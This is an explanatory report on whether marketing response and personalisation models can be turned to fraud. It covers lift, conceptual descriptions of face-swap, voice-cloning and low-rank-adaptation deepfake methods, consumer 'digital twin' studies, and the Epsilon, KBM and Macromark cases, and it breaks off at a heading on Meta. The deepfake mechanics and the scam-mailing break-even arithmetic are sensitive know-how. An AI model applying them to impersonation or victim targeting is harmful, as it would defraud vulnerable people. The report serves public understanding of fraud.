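# Turning consumer-prediction and personalisation models to fraud: deepfakes, identity theft and the limits of detection

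## What are response models, deepfakes and identity theft?

Companies use records of what their customers buy, read and click to train software that predicts what each person will do next. One kind, the response model, which marketers also call a propensity model, scores each person by how likely they are to answer an offer, click or buy. A personalisation model is a generative model that creates content for one person, such as an email based on that person's last purchase. Fraudsters can use both because, like advertisers, they want to reach people who are likely to respond and send them something persuasive. Fraudsters often need to impersonate someone as well. Deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that show a person doing or saying something they did not, can help with that. Stolen personal data can also help, even without AI.

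### Response models and lift

To build a response model, a company takes customer records from a past campaign and labels each one by whether the customer responded. Trained on these records, the model learns to assign a higher probability of responding to people who resemble those who responded before. The company then runs the model on people whose response it does not yet know, ranks them by score and contacts them from the highest score down until the budget runs out.

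The inputs to a response model can be quite ordinary. In *Network-Based Marketing*, Hill, Provost and Volinsky studied a telecommunications firm's direct-mail campaign from late 2004. They gathered more than 150 attributes per person, including past spending, replies to earlier mailings, credit score, home ownership and the ages of people in the household. They also looked at whether the person had been in contact with an existing subscriber. People with such contact took up the service at three to five times the rate of the groups the firm's marketers chose by their usual methods.

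Two decades later, the inputs are similar in kind but far more numerous. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the financial-technology company Revolut trained on 24 billion events (payments, trades, movements through the app and messages from the company) from 26 million user records. The model uses this kind of history to estimate, for example, whether someone who abandoned a credit application will open a follow-up message, or which products a person will take up after an email. With small adjustments, the same model also flags suspected fraud, so the same behavioural data already serves both selling and security.

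Marketers judge a response model by its lift, which is the response rate among the people the model scores highest, divided by the rate in the whole list. Suppose a company has a list of 1,000,000 people, of whom 0.5 per cent, or 5,000, would answer a mailing. It mails only the 100,000 people with the highest scores, and 2 per cent of them, or 2,000, respond:

lift = 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4

A tenth of the mailing has reached two-fifths of the responders. The 900,000 people left out include the other 3,000 responders, a rate of about 0.33 per cent. Of the 100,000 people with the best scores, 98,000 did not respond, so a high score means only that a person is more likely than average to respond. That is useful enough for anyone, honest or not, who pays per letter or per call.

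Published figures from working systems fall in this range or below it. In *Modelling customer lifetime-value in the retail banking industry*, Cowan, Mercuri and Khraishi (2023) found that the top-scored tenth of customers at the British bank NatWest were 3.2 times as likely as a randomly chosen customer to take up an investment product within a year. In *Latent Customer Segmentation and Value-Based Recommendation Leveraging a Two-Stage Model*, Gopalakrishnan, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran a live test at Walmart, comparing people picked by the model with people picked at random. Among those who had never taken part in a Walmart campaign, 0.34 per cent of the model's picks bought something, against 0.17 per cent of the random group, a lift of 2. Among lapsed customers, the same model achieved a lift of only 1.1, with rates of 0.76 and 0.68 per cent.

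Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also trained the Walmart model to estimate the probability that a person will buy only if a campaign prompts them, because a shop gains nothing by sending a discount to someone who would have paid full price. The highest scores go to the people a campaign is most likely to persuade, who are not necessarily the keenest shoppers. The model is then retrained on the responses to each campaign.

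### Generative models and deepfakes

A response model produces a number for each person, while a generative model produces text, sound or pictures. Ostroukhov and colleagues chose their design with this difference in mind because they wanted good predictions and did not need "open-ended generation". The two kinds of model have begun to overlap. *Large Behavior Model* (2026), for example, describes a language model, ordinarily used to generate text, that was trained on retail transactions to predict purchases and responses to promotions. The practical difference remains large for a fraudster, who can use scores to choose which of a million people to telephone but not to imitate the voice of someone's daughter.

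The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when internet users began placing celebrities' faces on other people's bodies in pornographic videos. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Bateman (2020) notes that the term has no agreed technical definition. He uses it only for video and audio, mainly face swaps and cloned voices, generated by a neural network trained on samples of the person. Common usage also includes still images. Bateman classes a generated portrait of someone who never existed as synthetic media, a broader category, rather than as a deepfake, but fraudsters can still use such a portrait as the face of an invented customer.

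### Three kinds of fraud and whom they deceive

Identity theft means using a real person's identifying data to open, take over or use accounts without their consent. According to Bateman, a criminal typically opens a credit card in the victim's name using personal details from a breached database. The criminal gets past the bank's identity check by posing as the victim, and never needs to speak to them.

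American regulators define identity theft more loosely. The rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, covers any fraud, attempted or completed, that uses a person's identifying information without authority. A current rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, counts a voice print and other unique biometric data as identifying information. Read literally, such wording might cover a phone call to a grandmother in her grandson's cloned voice. The narrower sense, tied to accounts, is more useful for working out which safeguard failed.

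A synthetic identity is an invented person whom a fraudster assembles from real and false data in order to open accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined*, which gives a definition that twelve fraud experts agreed on in 2021, divides this data into primary and supplemental elements. Primary elements, such as a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number, usually identify one person when combined. Supplemental elements, such as an address, a phone number or traces of online activity, make the identity more believable but cannot establish it alone. People use these identities to escape a bad credit record, to get a job or a flat, to borrow with no intention of repaying, and to launder money. Here too the fraudster deceives the bank's check, but there is no real customer to notice a strange bill and complain, and a lender may write the loss off as bad debt.

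In an impersonation scam, the fraudster poses as a trusted person or organisation and persuades the victim to send money or disclose information. The FTC (2026), which calls these imposter scams, received more than a million reports of them in 2025, with reported losses of $3.5 billion. The Federal Reserve's *ScamClassifier Model*, a voluntary scheme for classifying cases, lists false romantic partners, government officials, banks, businesses and relatives among the types. The bank's identity check may work perfectly and still not prevent the scam, because the deceived account holder logs in, passes the check and sends the money.

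Many cases involve more than one kind of fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Using the FraudClassifier and ScamClassifier Models Together* gives the example of a man who receives a text message that seems to come from his bank, follows the link and enters his online banking credentials. Later he finds payments he never made. The fraudster deceived the customer to get the credentials, then deceived the bank by using them, so the Federal Reserve classifies the case as both a scam and an account takeover. Anyone counting frauds will get different totals depending on whether they classify cases by who sent the payment or by how the fraud began.

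Identity theft can also involve fooling a person who is checking identity. In one of Bateman's scenarios, a criminal phones a wealthy woman's financial adviser and orders a transfer using a synthesised version of her voice. The adviser identifies her by her voice instead of by a password or identity document.

### The stages of a fraud

Frauds by imitation tend to have five stages: the fraudster chooses a target, makes contact, imitates someone, gets past a check and moves the money. Bateman recounts a 2019 case that included all five. Criminals chose a British employee who could send company funds and telephoned him, apparently using a cloned voice to imitate his superior, a German chief executive. The only check that seems to have mattered was the employee's own judgement. He recognised the slight accent and "the melody" of the voice, and then wired $243,000.

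Different tools help with different stages of a fraud. A response model could help the fraudster choose a target, and a personalisation model could help word the approach. A deepfake helps with the imitation and, where the identity check relies on a face or a voice, with passing the check. None of these tools moves money, so the fraudster also needs an account to receive it. A synthetic identity can be used to open one, so one fraud may depend on an account obtained through another. The order and importance of the stages also vary. In plain identity theft the fraudster may contact only the bank, while in an impersonation scam the victim often passes the bank's check on the fraudster's behalf.

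Deepfake detectors work at the stages of imitation and checking, and judging them takes three quantities. The detection rate is the share of fakes that a detector flags, the false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags, and the base rate is the share of all items examined that are fake. A manufacturer can measure the first two on a test set, but the base rate depends on who is calling or applying that day, much as the 0.5 per cent response in the mailing example depended on the list, not the model. When fakes are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms concern genuine people.

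### Early forecasts

People worried that personal data and deep learning would combine into a new kind of fraud before most of the evidence for it existed. Gupta (2018) called this fraud "Identity Theft 2.0" in *The Evolution of Fraud*, an article in the journal of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. He notes that attackers had compromised all 3 billion Yahoo accounts and more than 140 million people's records at the credit bureau Equifax, including Social Security numbers. Data brokers, companies that compile and sell profiles of consumers, held more personal data. An item that appears in two datasets can be used to join them, and each join makes the next one easier, which Gupta calls the mosaic effect. He argues that a criminal with a rich enough profile and convincing synthesised speech and video could operate a "virtual avatar"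 of a real person and even access government services in that person's name.

Gupta's argument about joining data was already well supported. He cites researchers who identified users in an anonymised set of Netflix film ratings by matching their scores for rare films with public ratings elsewhere. His argument about imitation was conjecture, and he concedes that synthesis systems then needed high-quality recordings. He is least convincing when he expects breached data to train generative networks, because a table of addresses and Social Security numbers contains no faces or voices to learn from, though it might help a caller who already has an imitated voice to use.

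Bateman was more cautious two years later. He wrote after a meeting of more than thirty experts, who disagreed sharply about the size of the danger. Because data was lacking, he worked through ten scenarios, asking what a deepfake would add to criminals' existing methods in each. He treated identity theft and imposter scams as separate scenarios and found the older methods hard to beat in both. A mass email can go to every employee of a company at once, while a deepfake call in 2020 took careful planning and a criminal typing to control the cloned voice. He rated the financial threat at the time as low and expected deepfakes to supplement existing tools in the most sophisticated crimes without fully displacing them.

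Much of that judgement depends on the cost of labour, which is the part better software is most likely to change. *AI technologies, identity theft and data selves* (2025), a later handbook chapter reviewing research on online identity theft, leans towards Bateman's view on whether AI would create a new class of crime or speed up an old one. It concludes that AI has increased the speed and scale of crimes that were already rampant, while also giving investigators new ways to detect them.

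## Can a model that predicts customers be turned into one that makes deepfakes?

A fraudster cannot literally turn a customer-response model into a deepfake generator, because the model's scores cannot be converted into a face or a voice. *Emerging threats in AI* (2026), a review of AI misuse, lists deepfakes from generative models and manipulation through recommendation algorithms as separate problems. But "repurposing" can also have a broader meaning than converting one model into another.

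In a looser sense, "turning" the model can mean that a company, or someone inside it, sells the scores to a new user without changing the model, as employees of the American marketing company Epsilon did when they sold lists of likely responders to fraudsters. It can also mean using the customer profiles, or the record of who responded to which message, to direct a separate system that writes or draws. Finally, one general-purpose model may both predict what a customer will choose and produce text, pictures or sound.

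### Why a score cannot become a face

A response model is a function of the form

p = f(x₁, x₂, …, x_d)

where the x's are d facts about a person and p is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the person will respond. The output is that one number, whereas a small colour photograph, 512 pixels on each side, consists of 786,432 numbers, and one second of ordinary telephone speech consists of 8,000. A response model has no part that could produce either.

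Running the function backwards does not produce a deepfake. Thousands of people on a long list may share a score of 0.02, and they can't be told apart by the score alone. Someone with full access to the model could work out which combinations of facts lead to that score, but the facts would be limited to spending, address and past replies, because the model was trained on nothing else.

The idea is more plausible for the many current models that first compress a customer's history into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and then compute the score from it. Face and voice generators use vectors of a similar size, but whether a fraudster could replace the last step of a response model with a generator depends on what the numbers in each vector describe.

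### How generators imitate a person

Early face-swapping programs used one encoder and two decoders. The encoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code, and each decoder is a network that rebuilds one person's face from that code. During training, photographs of both people go through the same encoder, so the code comes to describe what varies in both faces, such as expression, lighting and head direction. Each decoder learns what one person looks like. To swap the faces, the program encodes a frame showing the first person and rebuilds it with the second person's decoder, which produces the second person's face with the first person's expression.

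This design needs many pictures of both people and fresh training for every pair. Later designs add an identity encoder, a network of the kind used in face recognition, which turns a photograph into a vector that describes whose face it is. A generator then combines two inputs:

new frame = G(identity of the source face, pose and expression of the target frame)

The generator has already learned from many faces how identity vectors correspond to appearance, so it can work from only a few photographs of a new person, sometimes just one.

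Voice cloning is split into similar steps. A speaker encoder turns a recording into a vector that stays nearly the same whatever the person is saying. A synthesiser then uses this vector to turn a text into speech in that person's voice. Some systems take another person's speech instead of text and keep its timing and intonation. Others use no separate speaker vector and continue from a short recording, much as a language model continues a text.

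The third method starts from a general image generator. Such a model can turn random noise into a picture that fits a written description, but it cannot draw a private person whose photographs were not in its training data. A user can add that person's likeness by training the model further on a small set of photographs. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains that low-rank adaptation lets people do this with less computing power. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small set of additional numbers, which people can share as a separate file. Many of the files in the study came with a statement that the maker had used as few as 20 pictures, and a consumer computer is enough for the training.

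Hawkins and his colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute also counted these files on one public platform. They found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Almost 2,400 of the models appeared in the last month. The models came from 2,804 uploaders, one of whom contributed 975. "Celebrity" was a loose label, since at least one model depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

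These figures provide little direct evidence about fraud. Hawkins and colleagues examined about 2,000 models of real people more closely and found that 96 per cent depicted women, and the descriptions of many suggested that their makers wanted sexual images. The count also excludes models that people trade privately and stops at the end of 2024, so it doesn't show how many are available now. The small amount of material needed to make a model is relevant to fraud, because many people who are not famous have put 20 photographs of themselves online.

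### What a customer vector leaves out

All these methods need pictures or recordings of the person, or a vector computed from them. A customer vector is no substitute, even if it has the same length.

| Vector | Input | What it keeps | What training tends to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Purchases, payments, clicks, replies to offers | Habits that help predict the next action | Whatever does not help the prediction |
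| Face | Photographs | Features that distinguish one face from another | Lighting, pose, expression |
| Speaker | Recordings | Pitch, timbre, habits of pronunciation | The words, background noise |

If one identical twin has three children and a mortgage while the other lives alone and travels, their face vectors will be close together but their customer vectors will be far apart. Two strangers with the same income and weekly shop will show the opposite pattern.

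The positions in the two lists also don't correspond. The fortieth number might rise with grocery spending in a customer vector and relate to the jaw in a face vector. An engineer could train a third network to translate between them, using customers whose photographs were on file, but translation cannot add information that the purchases don't contain. Shopping records give some indication of age and sex, so for a customer who is a woman in her sixties, the network might learn to draw a plausible woman of that age. The picture would show a stranger, so it would not fool anyone who knew the customer or pass a check against her passport.

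A customer number links the two kinds of data. A bank that keeps both call recordings and payment records has the voice and the habits of the same person, and a thief who copies both databases can match them without any model. Gupta described this joining of datasets, which is a more practical danger than converting one vector into another.

### Advertising tools that generate and select

Advertising platforms already combine generators with data on how users respond, for ordinary commercial reasons. A generator makes several versions of an advertisement. The platform's ad delivery system estimates how likely each user is to respond to each version and chooses which one to show them. Users' responses then improve later estimates.

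Meta's developer documentation describes this arrangement in *Advantage+ Creative*, which creates multiple variations of an advertisement and shows each account holder the one they are most likely to respond to. Meta can also generate different backgrounds for product pictures and deliver the version expected to perform best. *Advantage+ Creative for Catalog*, which Meta updated in February 2026, also chooses the format of each advertisement, whether to include a description, and which description to use.

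The generated part now includes people. According to EMARKETER's *Meta ramps up genAI powered ad creation as marketers weigh consumer trust*, Meta announced in 2026 that brands would be able to make videos in the style of ordinary users' posts, with avatars and voiceovers. BestMediaInfo's *Meta adds AI dubbing, persona ads and creator APIs to boost performance* lists dubbing into other languages and "persona-based image generation" among the additions, and reports Meta's figure that nearly two million advertisers have used its video generator.

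TikTok (2026) offers a comparable suite called Symphony. One of its tools uses data from top-performing advertisements, current trends on the platform and the brand's goals to produce a finished video. Its avatars can read a script in more than 30 languages. TikTok labels all videos from its Creative Studio as AI-generated.

Data on past performance helps shape the video, but the presenter's face does not come from that data. 404 Media's *TikTok introduces AI avatars for ads* reported that when TikTok introduced the avatars in 2024, it said it had made its stock characters from footage of paid actors who had licensed their likeness. Brands could also order a custom avatar, which TikTok (2024) said could depict the brand's spokesperson or a creator who worked with it. A custom avatar shows a real person saying things that person never said, so it is technically a deepfake. It differs from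 the criminal kind because the person depicted has consented and the video is labelled.

For fraud, the selection step may matter as much as the avatars. It favours whatever gets a response, and a false investment offer can get clicks as well as an honest one. A fraudster who buys advertising does not need to steal a response model, because the platform applies its own for every advertiser it accepts.

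### Language models that simulate consumers

Prediction and generation overlap more in simulated consumers. A developer gives a language model information about a real person, such as an interview or survey responses, and asks it to answer new questions as that person would. Vendors call the result a digital twin. The prediction is itself generated text, and the same underlying model could also write an advertisement or a letter.

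Investors take the idea seriously. Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* that Simile, a company about a year old, was valued at $2 billion in July 2026. The American pharmacy company CVS Health had used 400,000 of Simile's AI twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims an accuracy of 85 to 99 per cent, based on its own measurements.

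Simile grew out of academic work. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, and repeated some of them two weeks later. In the current version of the study, which uses newer models than the first, the simulation picked a participant's exact answer to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes, as follows:

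| Basis for the answer | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85 per cent often quoted from the 2024 version measures the simulation's accuracy relative to how accurately participants reproduced their own answers. Calculated in roughly the same way, the newer result is 92 per cent (72.8 ÷ 79.5), although the simulation still gets more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

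Park and colleagues also tested an ordinary decision-tree classifier, a common technique for response models. It reached 72.6 per cent, practically the same as the language model, but it had to learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. The language model could predict answers to a question nobody had answered yet. In games played for real money, predictions based on the interviews and surveys were no better than those based on demographic facts.

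*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much less encouraging results from a larger set of tests. The researchers built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave 19 new studies to both the people and their twins. They scored accuracy by how close the two answers were, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 would get 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a model with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20, which is better than the 0.15 from demographics but still weak. The twins were roughly as good as a survey of ten people at estimating a whole group's average answer.

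Scores like these can look good because most people give fairly typical answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, also concludes that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured the individual.

Park's team found a clear benefit from personal information and Peng's found hardly any, probably in part because they asked different questions. The General Social Survey asks about religion, politics and family, which Park's participants had already discussed at length, whereas Peng and colleagues included new situations, such as whether someone would share a particular article. The models differed too. But both Peng's results and the games for money in Park's study suggest that knowing a person's opinions in detail helps more with predicting their other opinions than with predicting what they will do, which is what fraudsters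 care about.

A company might not need interviews. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from an existing German household survey and tested them on 183 questions the models had not been given. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, again scored by distance, and the highest correlation was 0.59. They argue that firms could do the same with the customer records, loyalty programmes and repeat surveys they already have. That would plainly be repurposing, but I would not take the German result as proof that it would work with every firm's data.

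 The survey holds more than 900 answers per person on work, family and attitudes, while a shop's loyalty records consist mostly of purchases.

Survey answers are only a proxy for buying. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, simulated consumers reached about 90 per cent of human reliability. The study compared them with 9,300 people's answers to hypothetical questions about personal-care products, not with their purchases (Popular AI, *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*, 2026).

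Tests against real purchases are newer, and their results are more mixed. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) gave models pictures of shop shelves and the purchase history of a real American household. Two of the three researchers work for a company called Intellicia. On average, a category in the simulated basket appeared in 29.1 per cent of the household's later trips. A category from one of the household's own past trips appeared in 28.8 per cent, so for a known customer the simulation added almost nothing to the purchase history. The simulations were more useful when that history was missing. Given only a description of the household and average purchase rates for an age group, they reproduced differences between demographic groups with correlations of 0.30 and 0.25 in two samples, against 0.13 for a regression trained on 383 households.

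Simulated shopping can also look more lifelike than it is. In *TwinStore* (2026), a classifier could at first easily tell a simulated shop's receipts from real ones, scoring 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the developers calibrated the system, the score fell to between 0.56 and 0.62. But a realistic receipt may not be the one a particular customer would have produced. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the harder task of predicting a real online shopper's exact next action. On data from only 49 shoppers, an untrained model was right 7.3 per cent of the time and a trained one 39.6 per cent. Removing the description of the shopper lowered the trained model's accuracy on this task by less than two percentage points, but made it much worse at predicting whether the visit would end in a purchase.

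*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) reports the test most relevant to persuasion. It used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen stopped each conversation at several points, had a language model write the customer's next message, and compared it with the real one. For customers who went on to pay, the two were similar. For those who did not, the simulated messages showed too much interest: 25.1 per cent of the real messages showed resistance, against 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still weighing the offer 75 per cent of the time, and real ones 45 per cent. Telling the model that it could lose interest did not fix this, because its messages for customers who had paid then became too reluctant.

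Anyone who rehearsed a pitch on such simulated customers would overrate it, and there is no obvious reason a fraudster would avoid the same mistake. This is an inference, because the studies cover surveys, shopping and sales, and do not show whether criminals use simulated customers at all. Criminals have used chatbots to profile victims, but summarising what is known about a person is simpler than predicting how that person will react.

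### What a fraudster could reuse

A buyer can use a resold customer ranking for fraud immediately, though it doesn't help them imitate anyone. They need only the names at the top of the list, not technical skill or access to the model. How well the ranking works for fraud depends on whether people who answer honest offers also answer dishonest ones. Lift does not always carry over to a new setting, even within one company, as the live test at Walmart showed.

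A fraudster who combines the customer data with a separate generator doesn't need the response model. The useful data are contact information, details that make a message believable, and records of which wording worked on whom. Photographs and recordings are useful too if the company stores them; otherwise the fraudster has to find them elsewhere. This is how marketing data could most directly support a deepfake, since the same stolen file might show whom to call, what to mention and which relative to imitate.

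A fraudster can reuse a general-purpose model whole, because it can both estimate how someone might react to an offer and write the message. Some versions can also produce images or sound. But a fraudster can usually get such a model without taking it from a marketing department. A company that has adapted one to its customers has added knowledge of what they buy, and the fraudster would still need a photograph or recording of a customer to imitate them.

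## Have consumer-prediction models been used to find victims for fraud?

Employees at two large American marketing companies, Epsilon and KBM, knowingly supplied fraudsters with names chosen with the help of the companies' response models. The fraudsters sent letters about prizes and psychic visions, and deepfakes do not appear in the court records. Evidence from online advertising is less direct, because an ad delivery system can show scam ads to receptive people without anyone at the platform intending it. Criminals have also begun to do their own profiling of victims.

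### How Epsilon's models found victims

Epsilon was one of the largest marketing companies in the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2021), which charged the company with conspiracy, describes its data business. Epsilon held purchase records from about 2,000 clients at a time. Its models analysed one client's dealings with customers alongside the other clients' records to list people likely to respond to that client's next campaign.

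Epsilon's clients generally had to share data about their own customers as well as pay. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2022), which charged two of Epsilon's managers, the company built each list mainly from the data of other clients in the same industry. This method suits an ordinary mail-order business, such as a seller of garden furniture, because past buyers may buy similar goods again. When the client mailed false prize notices, the closest match was another company doing the same, so the model was trained partly on data about people who had already been cheated.

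This required no change to the model, because a cheque sent to a fake psychic counts as a response, just as a cheque for a garden bench does.

Epsilon's Direct to Consumer Unit, which served companies that sold by post, handled these sales and brought in about 1 per cent of Epsilon's revenue. Between July 2008 and July 2017, the unit sold data on more than 30 million Americans to fraudulent mailers. Its staff called the people on these lists "opportunity seekers", and many of these people were elderly or otherwise vulnerable.

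Some of the data came from honest businesses, non-profit organisations and charities, including some with many elderly members. Someone who had only ever given to a charity could end up on a fraudster's list. The fraudsters also supplied their own customer records, which improved the lists that Epsilon could model for legitimate clients. This gave Epsilon a reason beyond fees to want fraudsters as clients.

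Epsilon continued to use data on one client's victims after a court had ordered the client to stop its fraud. The client sent tens of thousands of people form letters made to look like personal messages from a famous psychic. It bought data from Epsilon from 2008 until November 2014, when a federal court ordered it to stop committing mail fraud. In October 2015, an Epsilon employee offered another potential client a model based on the closed scheme's victims, mentioning that the scheme had been "popped". In February 2016, two employees worked on a model for other fraudulent clients, again using data on those victims.

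This client bought data on hundreds of thousands of consumers according to the 2021 charge, and on more than 2 million according to the 2022 indictment. The lower figure is safer to use because Epsilon formally accepted it.

Employees also saw many warning signs. In 2017 a new client claimed to have 178,000 customers, although its company name was less than sixty days old, its address was a private mailbox and its staff used free email accounts. An Epsilon salesman noticed all of this and told a colleague to be strict about payment, so that Epsilon would not lose much money if the client was shut down. The unit sold the client 5,000 names in May. In July the client reported that it had stopped mailing, and the salesman joked that perhaps its owners had gone to jail. Shortly afterwards Epsilon supplied it with another 24,000 names.

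### The settlement, the trial and the losses

Epsilon settled in January 2021. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after thirty months if the company kept to its terms. Epsilon, which had already closed the unit, accepted the facts as true and agreed to pay $150 million, of which $22.5 million was a penalty and $127.5 million was compensation for victims. By 2024, more than 200,000 people had received a total of $122 million in compensation.

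In 2024 a jury convicted two managers, Robert Reger and David Lytle, of conspiracy and several counts of mail and wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data* summarises evidence that the men used Epsilon's algorithms and a database of 100 million households to predict which consumers were most likely to respond to the frauds. In September 2024 the court sentenced Reger to 120 months in prison and Lytle to 48. Both appealed. Konieczny (2026), in *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*, reported that at a hearing in January 2026 the appeal judges questioned the conspiracy case against the former business manager.

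One client that bought nearly 100 lists took more than $23.7 million from more than 218,000 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*. The average loss was about $109. More than 12,000 of the victims paid more than 20 times. If each payment was $20, the fee in most of the indictment's examples, those 12,000 people, about one victim in eighteen, sent at least $5 million, or about a fifth of the total.

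According to the indictment, one victim, identified as R.H., posted four cheques in about five weeks in the summer of 2016, three for $20 and one for $30. Few banks would question such small cheques, and R.H. really had written them.

None of these documents gives the lift of Epsilon's models on fraudulent mailings, so nobody can tell from them how many victims the fraudsters would have found with an ordinary list. A rough calculation shows why they were willing to pay for a better one. If a letter costs 50 cents to print and post and asks for $20, a mailing of 1,000 letters costs $500 and breaks even when 25 people, or 2.5 per cent, pay. On a list where only 0.5 per cent respond, the fraudster takes in $100 and loses $400. A lift of 5 would raise the response rate to 2.5 per cent, enough to cover the cost of the mailing.

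Lifts of 2 to 4, like those NatWest and Walmart achieved with honest offers, would not be enough in this example. Victims who paid repeatedly could make up the difference, so the 12,000 repeat victims are important to the business as well as a sign of how vulnerable some people were.

### Other companies that sold lists

KBM ran a similar pooled database, which held records on more than 100 million households and served at least 2,500 clients at a time. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Notice of Agreement and Motion for Deferral of Prosecution* (2021), KBM admitted that between 2012 and 2018 its employees licensed data to more than a dozen clients they knew were fraudulent. One of them, an astrology scheme, received the names and addresses of more than 350,000 people before a court stopped it in November 2014, the same month as the order against Epsilon's astrology client.

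When a sample of another client's letters circulated in the office, the general manager of the unit replied, "Who responds to this stuff?? Obviously we have those people." The database already listed people who had answered similar letters, so the manager didn't need to understand why anyone would believe this one.

KBM's finance department looked into a sweepstakes client, found online complaints that it was a scam, and refused it credit, which held up the data. The general manager and a vice president then persuaded the department to reverse its decision, and KBM licensed more than 100,000 names to the client.

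KBM agreed to pay $42 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. KBM Group, LLC* divides this into $33.5 million for victims and an $8.5 million fine, and records that the court dismissed the case after the agreement expired in December 2023. KBM also removed the data of clients it had dropped, so that its pooled database no longer included them. Otherwise, records of victims' payments to those clients could have continued to shape new lists, as they did at Epsilon.

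Macromark, a list broker, did by hand much of what a response model does automatically. It arranged for fraudulent mailers to buy lists and to sell their own victims' names to others. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the best list for a fraudulent letter generally consisted of people who had fallen for a similar one, so Macromark kept copies of its clients' letters and used them to recommend lists. The *Information* contains the clearest statement in any of the cases that earlier victims were the most valuable names, but it includes no response rates to support the claim.

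Some people in the business refused. In 2012 a list owner told a Macromark executive about a man whose wife had Alzheimer's disease and believed she had won a prize. The owner then turned down every offer of that kind. Macromark carried on until postal inspectors searched its offices in September 2016.

The company pleaded guilty in 2020 and admitted that its lists had led to losses of at least $9.5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *List Brokerage Firm Pleads Guilty To Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. Norman Newman, one of its senior vice presidents, pleaded guilty the following year. The department's *List Broker Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes* reports that he also obtained data for fraudsters from companies with pooled databases, after he and others had shown those companies' employees samples of the letters. Fraudsters could therefore get a data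 company's records through a broker without dealing with the company directly.

A more recent case shows that a seller can do well without any model. Troy Murray, of North Carolina, sold lists of elderly Americans to lottery scammers in Jamaica from 2016 to 2023. In May 2026 a court sentenced him to 121 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Who Sold Personal Information of Over 7 Million Elderly Americans* describes at least 22,000 lists containing names, addresses, phone numbers and sometimes ages, and mentions neither a response model nor a deepfake. A list of 100 to 300 names typically cost $500.

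Murray's customers paid him more than $5.2 million, over half the $9.5 million that victims are known to have lost. Few scammers would keep buying names for seven years if the names cost over half of what they stole, so the true losses were probably much higher. Still, the prices suggest that scammers will pay a lot for names chosen on little more than age.

### How an ad delivery system finds victims by itself

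Epsilon's employees had to decide to sell a list to a fraudster. On a social media platform, the fraudster buys an advertisement and the ad delivery system chooses who sees it. Each time someone opens a page, the system holds an auction in which, roughly speaking, an advertisement's chance of winning depends on

value of showing the advertisement = advertiser's bid × predicted chance of a response

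Real systems also account for the quality of the advertisement. Suppose a scammer bids $2 per click and the system predicts a 0.5 per cent chance that a user will click. The bid is worth $10 per thousand views, so an honest advertiser offering the equivalent of $15 wins. Then the user clicks on a false investment offer out of curiosity. The system now predicts a 1.5 per cent chance of a click on similar offers, so the scammer's bid is worth $30 per thousand views and wins. The scammer may have asked only for adults in one country, and no one at the platform has identified this user as gullible.

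It is hard to show from outside that a platform's own model directs fraudulent advertisements to vulnerable people, because advertisers can also target them deliberately. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, tried to separate the two causes. They recruited 132 Facebook users, collected the advertisements each saw over three months, and sorted more than 32,000 of them into categories. They also asked participants what they thought of their advertisements, and used the answers to identify four categories as problematic, including deceptive advertisements and clickbait.

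Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to see these advertisements. Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22 per cent of the problematic advertisements, so the researchers concluded that Facebook's delivery had played a significant part in the uneven distribution.

That inference is reasonable, but it does not prove the cycle of clicks described above. The study measured who saw which advertisements, not what happened after someone clicked on one. The panel was small, and an advertisement can be problematic without being fraudulent. The study also did not separate advertisements with deepfakes from the rest. A deepfake of a celebrity might attract more clicks than a stock photograph, but the delivery system would treat those clicks the same way.

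### What Meta's internal documents add

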